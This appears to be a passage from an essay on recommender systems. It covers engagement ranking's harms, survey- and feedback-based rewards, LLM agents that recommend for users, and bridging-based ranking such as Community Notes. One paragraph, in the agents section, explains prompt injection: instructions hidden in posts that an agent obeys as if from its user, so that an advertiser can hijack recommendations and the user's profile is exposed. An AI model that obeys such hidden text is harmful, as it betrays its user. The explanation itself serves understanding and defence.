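Some of the evidence comes from Facebook's staff. In a 2016 presentation, which *The Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2020, the company's researchers attributed 64% of all decisions to join extremist groups to Facebook's recommendation tools. An employee wrote in 2019, in a document that Frances Haugen copied, that optimising for engagement was a significant part of why hate speech flourished on the platform. But the presentation came from research on German political groups, and the employee was writing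 about Facebook in general.

In 2020, Facebook found that over 70% of the views of a video by Wirathu, an anti-Rohingya monk in Myanmar, came from "chaining", in which the software suggests or plays another video when one ends. Facebook had banned Wirathu in 2018, but its moderators had missed this hateful video and its recommender was showing it to people. The 70% figure is the most precise one from Myanmar, but it dates from three years after the mass killings there.

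Amnesty relies largely on witnesses for the years before the killings. After riots in 2014, Facebook released stickers with messages such as "Think before you share", which people could add to hateful posts. Activists came to believe that the stickers made these posts more visible, because the ranking counted a sticker as engagement. An aid worker who lived in Myanmar from 2013 to 2018 remembered that the vilest comments got the most reactions and were displayed most prominently.

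These accounts fit what we know about engagement ranking, but they can't show how many people would have seen the same posts in a chronological feed. Much of the hatred came from organised campaigns with large followings. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, examines the military's part in these campaigns through 43 Facebook pages. A chronological feed would also have shown posts from such pages to their followers. So Amnesty's conclusion that Meta "substantially contributed" to the harm is easier to defend for moderation and ranking together than for ranking alone. BSR recommended that Facebook study how hate speech spread in Myanmar, using data that only the company has.

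Meta told Amnesty that it had invested significantly in Myanmar in response to the events of 2017, but that it could not discuss the period before them because of ongoing litigation. Rohingya refugees had filed claims in Britain and the United States in December 2021. The American class action sought $150 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amnesty says Meta amplified hatred during Myanmar's ethnic cleansing of Rohingya* (2022). Refugee groups in Bangladesh had also asked Meta for $1 million for education in the camps. Amnesty counted all three claims as active in September 2022.

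### Job advertisements that women or men don't see

People can also lose out because of what a recommender doesn't show them. A woman who never sees an advertisement for an engineering job can't be dissatisfied with it, and she may be happy with the shoe advertisement she sees instead.

An employer who advertises on Facebook chooses an audience and a budget, but the platform decides who in that audience sees the advertisement. It holds an automatic auction each time it has a slot to fill. An advertisement's value in the auction is roughly what the advertiser will pay for a click multiplied by the predicted chance of a click.

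Suppose an employer offers $1 per click on a job advertisement and doesn't target it by sex. If the model predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click, showing the advertisement is worth 2 cents for a man and 1 cent for a woman. If the best rival advertisement is worth 1.5 cents for everyone, the job advertisement wins only the auctions for men, so a difference of one percentage point in the prediction excludes all the women. This can happen even if the model has no data on sex, because browsing habits that differ between men and women can produce the same predictions.

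The price of reaching people can have this effect even when predicted clicks are the same for everyone. Suppose the model predicts 2% for everybody, so the job advertisement is always worth 2 cents. If shops compete harder for women's attention, and the best rival advertisement is worth 2.5 cents for women but 1.5 cents for men, the job advertisement again reaches only men. Real bids and predictions vary from person to person, so this usually skews the audience rather than excluding a group entirely.

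For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran an advertisement for careers in science and technology in 191 countries and asked for it to reach both sexes. Over 20% more men than women saw it, although women who saw it were no less likely to click. Price could explain the gap. Young women are an expensive audience, so a system that spends a budget efficiently will buy more views from men.

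Ali and colleagues' *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) shows that both mechanisms operate on Facebook. The researchers bought advertisements with the same inclusive targeting and found that changing either the budget or the content changed who saw them. Advertisements for lumber industry jobs reached an audience about 90% male, while those for supermarket cashier jobs reached one about 85% female. The researchers also made some pictures almost transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the image. The audiences remained skewed, so Facebook must have been predicting people's interest from the picture, not just responding to their clicks.

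Inequality in who sees an advertisement appears only when its whole audience is compared with the people who could have seen it, so a reward that adds up individual viewers' reactions can't measure it. In 2022 Meta agreed to make this kind of comparison to settle a US Department of Justice case over housing advertisements. It built a system that compares the sex and estimated race of the people who see a housing advertisement with those of the eligible audience, then adjusts delivery to reduce the gap. Meta also committed to extending the system to job and credit advertisements in the United States.

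In a non-binding ruling in February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex when showing job advertisements to Dutch users. Later that year, France's Defender of Rights found that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements amounted to indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage.

### Creators who compete for engagement

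Ranking also affects the people who make the posts, as Polish politicians and BuzzFeed told Facebook after its 2018 ranking change. When these people change what they post in response, they change what the system can recommend. The simulations of Netflix's recommenders kept the same films and series throughout, so they couldn't detect this effect.

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models a contest between creators who each make one item. Each creator chooses how much quality and how much clickbait to put into the item, with clickbait meaning any trick that attracts engagement but makes the item worse for users. Quality costs the creator more than clickbait. The platform shows each user the item with the highest expected engagement, as long as it is no worse for the user than seeing nothing, and the chosen creator earns 1.

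In a simple version with two creators and identical users, clickbait is free and each unit of quality costs 1. A plain item made with no effort is worth 1 to a user. Then:

user's benefit = 1 + quality − clickbait

engagement = quality + clickbait

Clickbait takes no effort and helps an item win, so both creators add it until the user's benefit is zero, beyond which the platform wouldn't show the item. A creator can then beat the other only through higher quality, which also leaves room for more clickbait. In equilibrium, each picks a quality at random between 0 and 1. A creator who picks 0.6 has a 60% chance of winning and puts in 0.6 units of effort. Expected reward equals effort at every other level too, so neither creator can do better by changing strategy. The winner's quality is 0.67 on average.

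The table compares this with two other rankings, each with the items creators would make in response.

| Ranking by | Average quality shown | Average clickbait shown | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking leaves users worse off than random recommendations whenever all users are alike and a plain item has some value to them. Engagement ranking produces better work, but clickbait cancels out everything users would have gained from it. If a plain item has no value, both methods leave users with nothing.

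The result doesn't hold for all audiences. When users differ in how much clickbait they tolerate, engagement ranking sometimes beats random recommendations and sometimes doesn't, even with only two types of user. Real audiences are far more varied, so the theorem shows harm that competition can cause, but we can't infer from it what competition has done on a particular platform.

In the model, when clickbait takes more effort to produce, creators put more of their effort into it and less into quality. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms could improve quality by publishing their formulas, as Twitter did in 2023, because creators would no longer waste effort working out how to exploit them. But higher quality doesn't necessarily benefit users, who gain nothing in the example even though clickbait already takes as little effort as possible.

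A company that cares only about engagement may lose out too. If there are many types of user, each creator may aim at just one. Creators then gain less from winning, so they invest less in quality, and total engagement can fall below what ranking by quality would have achieved.

If better measures of satisfaction let the platform rank items by the user's benefit, creators in this model would have no reason to use clickbait. But the shopkeeper in the first example would be no better off.

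Immorlica and colleagues used data from the 2023 Twitter audit to test one of the model's predictions, that quality and clickbait rise together. They measured quality by the number of likes and clickbait by the author's anger. The correlation was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Both are weak, and likes are a doubtful measure of quality because anger may attract likes regardless of quality.

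Myanmar provides more direct evidence that publishers adapt. In 2016 Facebook introduced Instant Articles there, which let publishers earn advertising revenue from articles people read inside Facebook. Amnesty International cites research by Victoire Rio on the ten websites with the most Facebook engagement in the country. Six of them belonged to legitimate media in 2015, two by 2017 and none by 2018, as sites publishing clickbait and fake news replaced them.

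The owners of such sites could earn thousands of dollars a month, ten times the average salary. Some spread stories that Muslims were hiding weapons in mosques, but Rio found that not all of the owners had political motives; they published what attracted readers. Ranking alone can't explain the change, because the programme also introduced a new payment for engagement, and Myanmar's politics and internet use were changing quickly. But the established publishers lost much of their audience, a harm that wouldn't appear in any reader's rating of an article.

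### People who would rather nobody used the app

Somebody can use an app every day, benefit from it and still wish it didn't exist. If all your friends organise their social lives on Instagram, you may stay mainly to avoid missing out. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this among college students who used TikTok or Instagram.

In a 2023 working paper, Bursztyn and colleagues had university students make choices about deactivating TikTok and Instagram that could affect how much money they received. The students first stated how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else carried on as usual. On average, they wanted $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They then valued a deactivation that would also include the other students at their university. On average, they would have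 paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave TikTok and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

We can combine these amounts by valuing a university without the app at zero. A student who would pay $28 to move from the present situation to that one values the present at −$28. The same student would need $59 to be the only one to leave the app, so leaving alone is worth −$87.

| Who uses the app | TikTok | Instagram |
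|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 |
| Everybody | −$28 | −$10 |
| Everybody else | −$87 | −$57 |

Researchers usually value a free app by asking how much people would have to be paid to give it up while others keep using it. By that measure, TikTok is worth $59 to the average student. But that figure includes the harm that other people's use does to someone who leaves. When Bursztyn and colleagues account for this harm, the estimated benefit to students of both TikTok and Instagram becomes negative.

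In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people may keep visiting an app that makes its alternatives worse, even though they would be better off if the app didn't exist. This weakens the argument that users will leave a feed that is bad for them.

The amounts are averages, and some students would be sorry to see either app go. Students at the same university also depend on one another's plans more than most adults do, so the trap may be weaker elsewhere. Life without an app that everybody uses is also difficult to predict. When Allcott and colleagues paid adults to leave Facebook or Instagram while their friends stayed, the adults felt slightly better on average, which would be surprising if being left out harmed them much. People may overestimate what they will miss, or they may miss things, such as invitations, that hardly affect their answers about mood.

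The experiment measured the value of whole apps, so it can't show how much of the trap comes from ranking. A recommender that satisfied its users better wouldn't necessarily weaken the trap. Users would enjoy better videos more, but more people might join and talk about them, and anyone who stayed away would miss more.

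## Can the reward measure what users value?

A platform can look for better evidence of what users value than clicks and viewing time, while still leaving the judgement to them. It can ask them about posts, analyse their behaviour more carefully, or let them tell the recommender what they want.

### Training on survey answers

Like YouTube, Facebook uses a few survey answers to predict the ones it doesn't collect. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes the method for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers "To what extent does this video match your interests?" and collects thousands of answers a day on a scale from 1 to 5. It weights the answers to correct for the kinds of people who rarely respond, then converts each one to a yes or a no.

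A small model learns to predict the yes-or-no survey answer. Its inputs include predictions from the main ranking model, such as the chance that the viewer will like or share the video. In effect, it learns which combinations of expected behaviours go with a video that matches the viewer's interests. Facebook has those predictions for every video it ranks, so it can estimate a survey answer for each one. The estimate goes into the ranking formula as another term.

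Facebook previously used rules of thumb to guess people's interests, and only 48.3% of the videos those rules picked matched people's interests, according to the surveys. The new model raised this to 63.2%, so more than a third of its picks still did not match. In an A/B test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and engagement rose by 5.2%. All of these figures come from Meta itself.

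Other platforms have similar trouble predicting answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms, five of which were already using surveys about individual items. One platform said that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with the real answers. A correlation that weak says little about a single post, but it can still help with ranking. If predictions and answers are both roughly normally distributed, the 1% of posts with the highest predictions would get answers about half a standard deviation above average.

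The wording of a survey question matters too. Workshop participants had found that asking whether a post makes the respondent angry gets significantly different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. They had also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which may be why YouTube once offered choices from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

A company can also choose a survey question because of the answers it produces. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Few people would object to that, but a company can equally choose a question that suits its business. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a question developed at Meta about how likely viewers are to return to the platform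 for more posts like the one they have just seen. The answers predicted who would come back the next day better than answers about whether a video was worth the viewer's time, although people who expect to return to a feed may also wish they wouldn't.

Surveys are harder to manipulate than like counts because the platform chooses the respondents at random. Predicted survey answers are easier to manipulate than real ones because they depend partly on ordinary behaviour such as sharing. A creator who persuades viewers to share a video may raise its predicted rating without making anyone more satisfied. A question about one video also can't measure the effect of watching fifty similar ones.

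### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Pressing certain buttons shows what a user values almost as directly as a survey answer does. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used one such button to work out how much every other behaviour reveals about value. They studied notifications that Twitter's software selected, such as the news that several friends had liked a tweet. Users could press "See less often" on a notification, and the researchers assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

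As an invented example, suppose users value half of all notifications and press the button on 2% of all notifications, only ever on unwanted ones. They then press it on 4% of unwanted notifications. Suppose they also press it on 3% of the notifications they have clicked on. If the 4% rate also applies to unwanted notifications that users click on, three-quarters of clicked notifications would be unwanted, compared with half of all notifications, so a click would be a bad sign.

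This conclusion is wrong because people often click to find out what a tweet is about before they decide they want fewer like it. The calculation should use the rate at which people press the button on unwanted notifications they have clicked on. If that rate is 10%, only 30% of clicked notifications are unwanted and users value the other 70%. The same rate works for replies, which come after a click. If users press the button on 1% of the notifications they reply to, 10% of those are unwanted and users value the other 90%.

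To estimate how people treat unwanted notifications, Milli and colleagues used notifications that Twitter had sent at random. They assumed that users valued none of these and half of the ones the software chose. This method is rough, and they say it needs care. They then fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users. The table shows the estimated chance that a user valued a notification, given what the user did with it.

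| Behaviour | Ignoring that people click first | Allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched a video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Followed a link | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The method also handles combinations of signals that a weighted sum would miss. When a user opened a notification from the phone's home screen and then stayed in the app for a long time, the estimated chance that they valued the notification was 0.91. When they clicked it from inside the app, a long stay implied only a 0.64 chance, presumably because they were already using the app. Twitter could also refit the model when habits changed, as when videos began to play automatically and watching one became a weaker sign of interest.

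Milli and colleagues checked whether these estimates looked sensible, but did not report whether ranking notifications this way left users better off. They left out engagement results, arguing that engagement can't validate a measure intended to differ from it. Survey answers would have been a better test.

The method defines value by users' use of the "See less often" button, so somebody who replies in fury but never presses it seems to have valued the tweet. So does somebody who keeps watching against their better judgement. The method also estimates only whether a user valued something, not how much. People can also abuse the button. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Twitter users who reported or dismissed posts to help a cause. Some platforms respond by limiting how much such signals count.

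### Rewarding people's return

*Ranking by Engagement* (2023) explains that company executives care most about long-run retention, usually measured by how many people use the app each day, and would give up a lot of engagement to improve it. Rewarding retention could therefore make a recommender avoid some posts that attract clicks but gradually put people off the app.

In a long-term test, Facebook kept a group of users, called a holdout, on a ranking that lacked several penalties for low-quality posts, including those for clickbait and for pages full of advertisements. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. Watch time on YouTube similarly fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks after the company demoted tabloid-style videos, then recovered and rose above that of a holdout.

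Cunningham and colleagues say that tests usually last one or two weeks. If both companies had run a test that short and judged it on activity alone, they would probably have made the wrong decision, even for their own business. Workshop participants generally believed that many quality measures raise retention in the long run, and several platforms said that predictions from at least one of their surveys do too. However, the researchers knew of no clear public evidence for the claim about surveys.

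Optimising for retention would not justify abandoning engagement ranking. In a study published in 2022, users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users with a ranked feed. Several platforms also reported that users with chronological feeds were less likely to keep coming back. Retention is also difficult to optimise directly, because a person who stops using an app has seen thousands of posts and the log doesn't show which of them affected that decision. Finding the best ranking weights by experiment would require many large, long tests, while estimates from past behaviour confuse the effects of the ranking with differences between users.

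A company that could maximise retention would still be maximising a proxy. Users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model keep visiting until a visit is worth less than staying away, and real people also return out of habit or because of their friends. Someone who learns to mend a bicycle from a few videos and then leaves counts as a loss, even though they got what they wanted.

A company can also raise retention without improving what it recommends, by sending more notifications or making accounts harder to delete. To find out whether returning users are better off, it has to ask them. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its change to "meaningful social interactions", comparing them with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over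 one to six months. Narrower questions are more useful. For instance, a company can reduce how often teenagers report unwanted contact from strangers even when it can't detect a change in their overall well-being.

### Offering something unusual alongside something popular

Engagement can be a misleading measure of value even when people choose only what is good for them, because it doesn't record how much they gain. A film that someone slightly prefers to an early night counts the same as one they will love for years. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) study the consequences in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*.

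In their model, the recommender shows a user two items at each visit, and the user picks one or neither. Doing something else is worth 0 to everybody, and a popular item is worth 1. A niche item is worth −1 to most people and a great deal to a few fans. If 1 user in 1,000 is a fan, each fan values it at 999, which makes the average value 0. The user's mood adds a random amount to every option. The chance that a user picks one of two items worth *a* and *b* is then:

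(*e*<sup>*a*</sup> + *e*<sup>*b*</sup>) / (1 + *e*<sup>*a*</sup> + *e*<sup>*b*</sup>)

With two popular items, this chance is 84%. If the recommender replaces one of them with a niche item, the chance falls to 76% for people who aren't fans. When fans are rare enough, a recommender that maximises engagement therefore never shows anybody a niche item, so it never identifies the fans.

Besbes and colleagues propose that the recommender start by showing each user one niche item and one popular item. Fans of the niche almost always choose the niche item, so the first time a user doesn't, the recommender switches permanently to popular items. For most users, this happens on the first visit.

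The table compares this policy with showing only popular items, in the limit where fans are extremely rare. The discount factor is how much the company values each visit relative to the one before, so 0 means it cares only about the present visit. The researchers analyse lists of two items, and the last column applies their formula to a recommender that can show only one item.

| Discount factor | Utility, two items | Engagement, two items | Engagement, one item |
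|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +29.3% | −10.6% | −63% |
| 0.9 | +51.1% | −1.2% | −8.3% |
| 0.99 | +53.4% | −0.12% | −0.86% |
| 0.999 | +53.7% | −0.011% | −0.086% |

When the system shows only one item, trying the niche item means removing the popular one, and the chance that somebody who dislikes the niche item picks anything falls from 73% to 27%. Showing both items lets that person still pick the popular one, which reduces the engagement lost in the trial by a factor of about six to eight. But the trial is so short that even with one item, a company that values future visits almost as much as the present one loses less than 1% of engagement.

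Utility rises on average, but fans receive all of the gain and everyone else loses slightly during the trial. The conflict between utility and engagement also depends on fans being very rare. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same formulas imply that the trial also raises total engagement once more than about 1 user in 160 is a fan, because fans pick something at every visit after the trial. A company that patient would therefore run the trial even if it optimised only engagement.

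The model gives a good reason to try unusual items early, but the 53% gain shouldn't be read as an estimate for a real platform. The model also assumes that people always pick what is best for them, so it doesn't help with feeds that exploit temptation. If a platform reserved a slot for niche items, creators of unpopular videos would have a reason to present them as niche.

### Buttons and written requests

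A platform can let users change the ranking themselves instead of guessing what they want. Meta (2026) lists "interested" and "not interested" buttons among its tools, and Facebook users can also type what they want to see more or less of. Buttons may have a limited effect. Social Media Today reports that pressing "Show Less" on a reel temporarily lowers a ranking score, and regulators have criticised TikTok's "not interested" button.

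Few people use such controls. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that at most a few percent of users touched any control other than the follow button. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. A company can therefore offer a control that is off by default and be fairly confident that the feed will hardly change.

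Negative feedback is rare, but it is still useful if the platform learns from it. In a 2022 analysis, Facebook found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. The company trained a model to predict who would dislike a post, using signals such as clicks on the X that dismisses it, and added the predictions to the ranking. People then rated posts 3.3% higher on whether they were worth their time, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

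Written requests can express much more than a button can, such as a wish for posts that are funny but not mean. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, show how to turn a request into ranking scores:

score = usual score + (weight of the request × how well the item fits the request)

A large language model can judge how well an item fits a user's request, but asking it about every item would take far too long. Carroll and colleagues therefore collected 220,000 judgements about films from a language model in advance, using simulated requests. They trained two smaller models to imitate these judgements. One turns a request into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a film. Multiplying the numbers in the same position on each list and adding up the products gives the estimated fit.

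If the first number stood for calm and the second for violence, a request for a gentle film might become (0.9, −0.8). A quiet drama at (0.8, 0.1) would then score 0.72 − 0.08 = 0.64, while a war film at (0.2, 0.9) would score 0.18 − 0.72 = −0.54. Real lists are much longer, and their numbers have no such labels. The system can compute the films' lists beforehand, so a new request needs only one new list. This makes the method fast enough to help choose the candidates as well as reorder them.

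The researchers first tested how far requests could move one person's recommendations towards another's. They started with the best combination of filters for genre and decade, then let a language model write up to three requests. The requests removed 30% to 45% of the difference that the filters left.

They then asked 19 users of the film site Letterboxd to look for films for eight minutes using only the filters and for eight minutes using both the filters and written requests. The table shows average ratings out of 7 and shares of the recommended films.

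| Measure | Filters only | With requests |
|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Films already watched | 15% | 5% |
| Films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |

All of these differences except the last are statistically significant. Carroll and colleagues conclude that requests improved satisfaction without reducing engagement, but a study of 19 people is too small to rule out a modest loss of engagement. The participants were also film enthusiasts with a task to complete, so they had a reason to write requests. People who open a feed to relax may not bother. Workshop participants raised a similar doubt about typing full sentences to an assistant.

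A request covers only what the user thinks to mention. The company also chooses how much weight requests get, so it could accept them and give them almost no effect, although Carroll and colleagues point out that it could let users set the weight themselves. On a social feed, people would have a reason to write posts that the language model would rate as thoughtful or kind, much as website owners now write for search engines.

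### Agents that recommend on the user's behalf

A written request still goes to software that the platform controls. In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the…*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) argue for taking control of the recommender away from the platform.

Today's recommenders learn what a post is about largely from how people react to it. This takes a huge number of recorded reactions, which only a large platform can collect, and the better recommendations then attract more users. Lazar and colleagues argue that language models break this cycle because they can read the post and discuss the user's wishes directly. A small company, or even an individual, could then run a good recommender without tracking anybody. An agent (a language model that can use other software) could search several networks, blogs and mailing lists and assemble one feed.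 Users could ask why it showed them something and correct its description of their preferences.

Lazar and colleagues answer many objections, with varying success. They expect language models to keep getting cheaper to run. They concede that there is no easy solution to the objection that people prefer a feed that takes no effort, and that designers will have to find a balance. They think regulators have the authority to stop platforms from obstructing independent agents, but regulators would have to choose to use it. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) predicts that the major platforms would undoubtedly restrict agents from browsing their sites, and describes networks built on open standards, such as Mastodon, as more promising.

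Security may be the hardest problem. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page or post, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. An advertiser could use this to get a product recommended, and a hijacked agent would also hold a detailed description of its user. Lazar and colleagues call the threat serious but not clearly worse than the present situation, which is hard to judge until somebody has run such agents on a large scale.

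The company that supplies the agent may also earn money from advertising or from time spent with the agent, which would give it the same reason as a platform to favour engagement. Even an agent that serves its user well could harm others. If asked to find what its user enjoys, it would pass on the false rumour about the shopkeeper unless somebody had also told it to consider people outside the conversation.

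## Can feeds be ranked for social values without losing users?

To protect people like the shopkeeper, a platform has to reward something besides the reader's satisfaction. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) looked at how large companies had tried to do this and found a common procedure, which they call values engineering. Staff first name a concept, such as clickbait or healthy conversation. People label examples of it, and engineers train a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) to imitate the labels. The company can then add the classifier's output to the ranking formula, use it to remove items, or favour new versions of the system that show less clickbait.

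Facebook at first fought clickbait with simple metrics, such as how long readers stayed on a page and how often they shared what they clicked on. Classifiers trained on labelled examples worked better, probably because they drew on far more human judgements.

Stray and colleagues (2022) give the example of a news service that wants to show readers a wider range of political views. Human raters judge whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives, and a model learns to predict their judgements. Diversity is a property of a whole list, so the recommender has to score lists instead of single articles, which takes more computation. If an A/B test then shows a fall in engagement, the teams negotiate over whether the extra diversity is worth it. After the launch, the company limits how far later changes may reduce diversity, because a team working on something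 else could otherwise undo the improvement by accident.

The same researchers had already criticised this approach in 2021. Companies fix problems one at a time, often after the problems have become widespread, and each fix takes months or years. Designers address only the problems they notice, and they judge what counts as a problem by their own moral views.

### Approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking relies less on the designers' views, because it favours items approved by people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes, which Twitter launched as Birdwatch. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, other users rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful, and software uses the ratings to select the notes everybody sees.

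Counting votes would be a poor way to decide. People who follow a post's author are more likely to come across its notes and rate them, so the raters may come mostly from one side. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, therefore predict each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The rater term is high for people who tend to rate notes helpful whatever they say. The viewpoints are positive or negative numbers, so their product raises the prediction when rater and note lean the same way and lowers it when they lean in opposite ways. The note term covers the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain. Raters are not asked about their politics. The software uses matrix factorisation, as Netflix once did, to find the numbers that best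 reproduce the ratings people gave. Netflix used the method to make predictions for each subscriber, whereas Twitter ranks notes by the note term, which is the same for every reader.

In an invented example, ten people rate each note. The overall mean is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and viewpoints are −1 for left-wing raters and +1 for right-wing raters.

| Note | Left-wing raters who found it helpful | Right-wing raters who found it helpful | Share of all raters | Note viewpoint | Note term |
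|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | −0.5 | 0 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 8 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 90% | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Note A has 80% approval, but its viewpoint explains all of it. The formula predicts 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for a left-wing rater and 0.5 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for a right-wing one, which matches the ratings with a note term of zero. Note B has the same approval, but it comes from both sides, so the note term has to explain it instead of viewpoint. An earlier version of Birdwatch recommended notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful, so it would have chosen C and rejected B, whereas the new formula ranks B first.

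Wojcik and colleagues tested the chosen notes in surveys of Twitter users. People who saw a note were less likely to agree with the misleading claim, an effect comparable to that of professional fact-checks. On Twitter itself, people who saw the notes were less likely to share the posts. All the researchers worked for Twitter, but the company published the code and the ratings.

Approval from both sides is still a proxy. It filters out notes that please only one side, but not notes that both sides wrongly approve. An accurate note that one side hates gets a low note term, just like note A. The method also accounts only for divisions that show up in the ratings. In Myanmar in 2017, for example, people who disagreed about everything else could have approved of a post against the Rohingya.

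### Five rankings on three platforms

Community Notes chooses from a small number of notes that people have rated. A feed contains far more posts, and hardly anyone has rated them in this way. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could judge the posts instead. The organisers invited other researchers to propose rankings that might improve relations between political groups, and expert judges assessed the entries. The experiment included three of these entries and two rankings by the organisers.

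The experiment covered 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X for about six months around the 2024 presidential election. A browser extension sent the first few dozen posts of each feed to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts within half a second. The researchers randomly assigned two-sevenths of the participants to the platforms' ordinary rankings and one-seventh to each of these:

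- Uprank Bridging moved posts and comments up if they showed qualities such as reasoning, compassion, curiosity and respect. It used classifiers from Perspective, a tool made by Google's Jigsaw unit, which helped to fund the experiment.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and also moved down posts that contained insults, threats, stereotypes or moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that contradict party stereotypes, such as a liberal figure expressing doubts about immigration.
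- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with others that a language model expected both the average Republican and the average Democrat to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, matched to topics the user had been seeing. They made up at most 15% of the feed.

The researchers had also planned to reward nuance, but they dropped the nuance classifier because it responded mostly to the length of a comment.

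The table shows the effects compared with the ordinary rankings. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level. The experience index combines questions about whether people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen something bad for the world.

| Ranking | Affective polarisation (SD) | Experience index (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | Reddit | X | All three sites |
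|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.26 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* | −0.06 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* | +0.06 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* | −0.30* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 | −0.03 |
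| Published result for all five | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | −0.20* | +0.32* | −0.19 |

### How much did polarisation fall?

On a scale from 0 to 100, participants felt about 40 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other one. The new rankings narrowed this gap by about 1.5 points. The gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. Participants seem to have become slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, though neither change is statistically significant on its own. They also came to trust people in general a little more.

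The evidence for the fall in polarisation is fairly weak. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and a rough calculation suggests that the fall would no longer be significant after a strict correction for that number of tests. The 1.5-point change is significant only at the 10% level. Among participants who hadn't used X in the two weeks before the experiment, the fall was 0.015 SD and could be due to chance. However, all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, which would be somewhat unusual if none of them worked.

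*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, contrasts the result with the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments, which found no effect, and suggests that those experiments tested the wrong changes. That may be true, but they could also have missed an effect this small.

The experiment was too small to show which ranking works best. Diverse Approval, the ranking most similar to Community Notes, had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation. However, it relied on a language model's predictions of what the two sides would like, and nobody had systematically checked those predictions. Its lack of a detectable effect is therefore weak evidence about a feed that used real approval from both sides.

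### What it cost in time and experience

The two rankings that clearly reduced polarisation had almost no effect on total time across the three sites. Participants spent about 8.5 minutes a day on these sites on their computers, and the margins of error rule out losses of more than about 4%. Participants shifted time between platforms, mostly away from Facebook and towards X, but the team doesn't know why. Stray and colleagues conclude that companies haven't necessarily found the feed that is best for business, so they may be able to improve a feed for society without hurting their business.

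The gain on X in the last row of the table is too high. The row's time figures are nearly identical to those the researchers give for the two Perspective rankings alone, and a simple average of the five separate effects on X is +0.13 minutes. The statistical model compares people who started on the same date, so the three rankings that started a month later may have contributed nothing to the pooled figure. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by about 17%.

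Time spent on a computer also doesn't show whether a platform would lose users, because someone who disliked the altered feed could open the same app on a phone, where the extension had no effect. The paper doesn't report how many people stopped coming back altogether, which a company would want to know.

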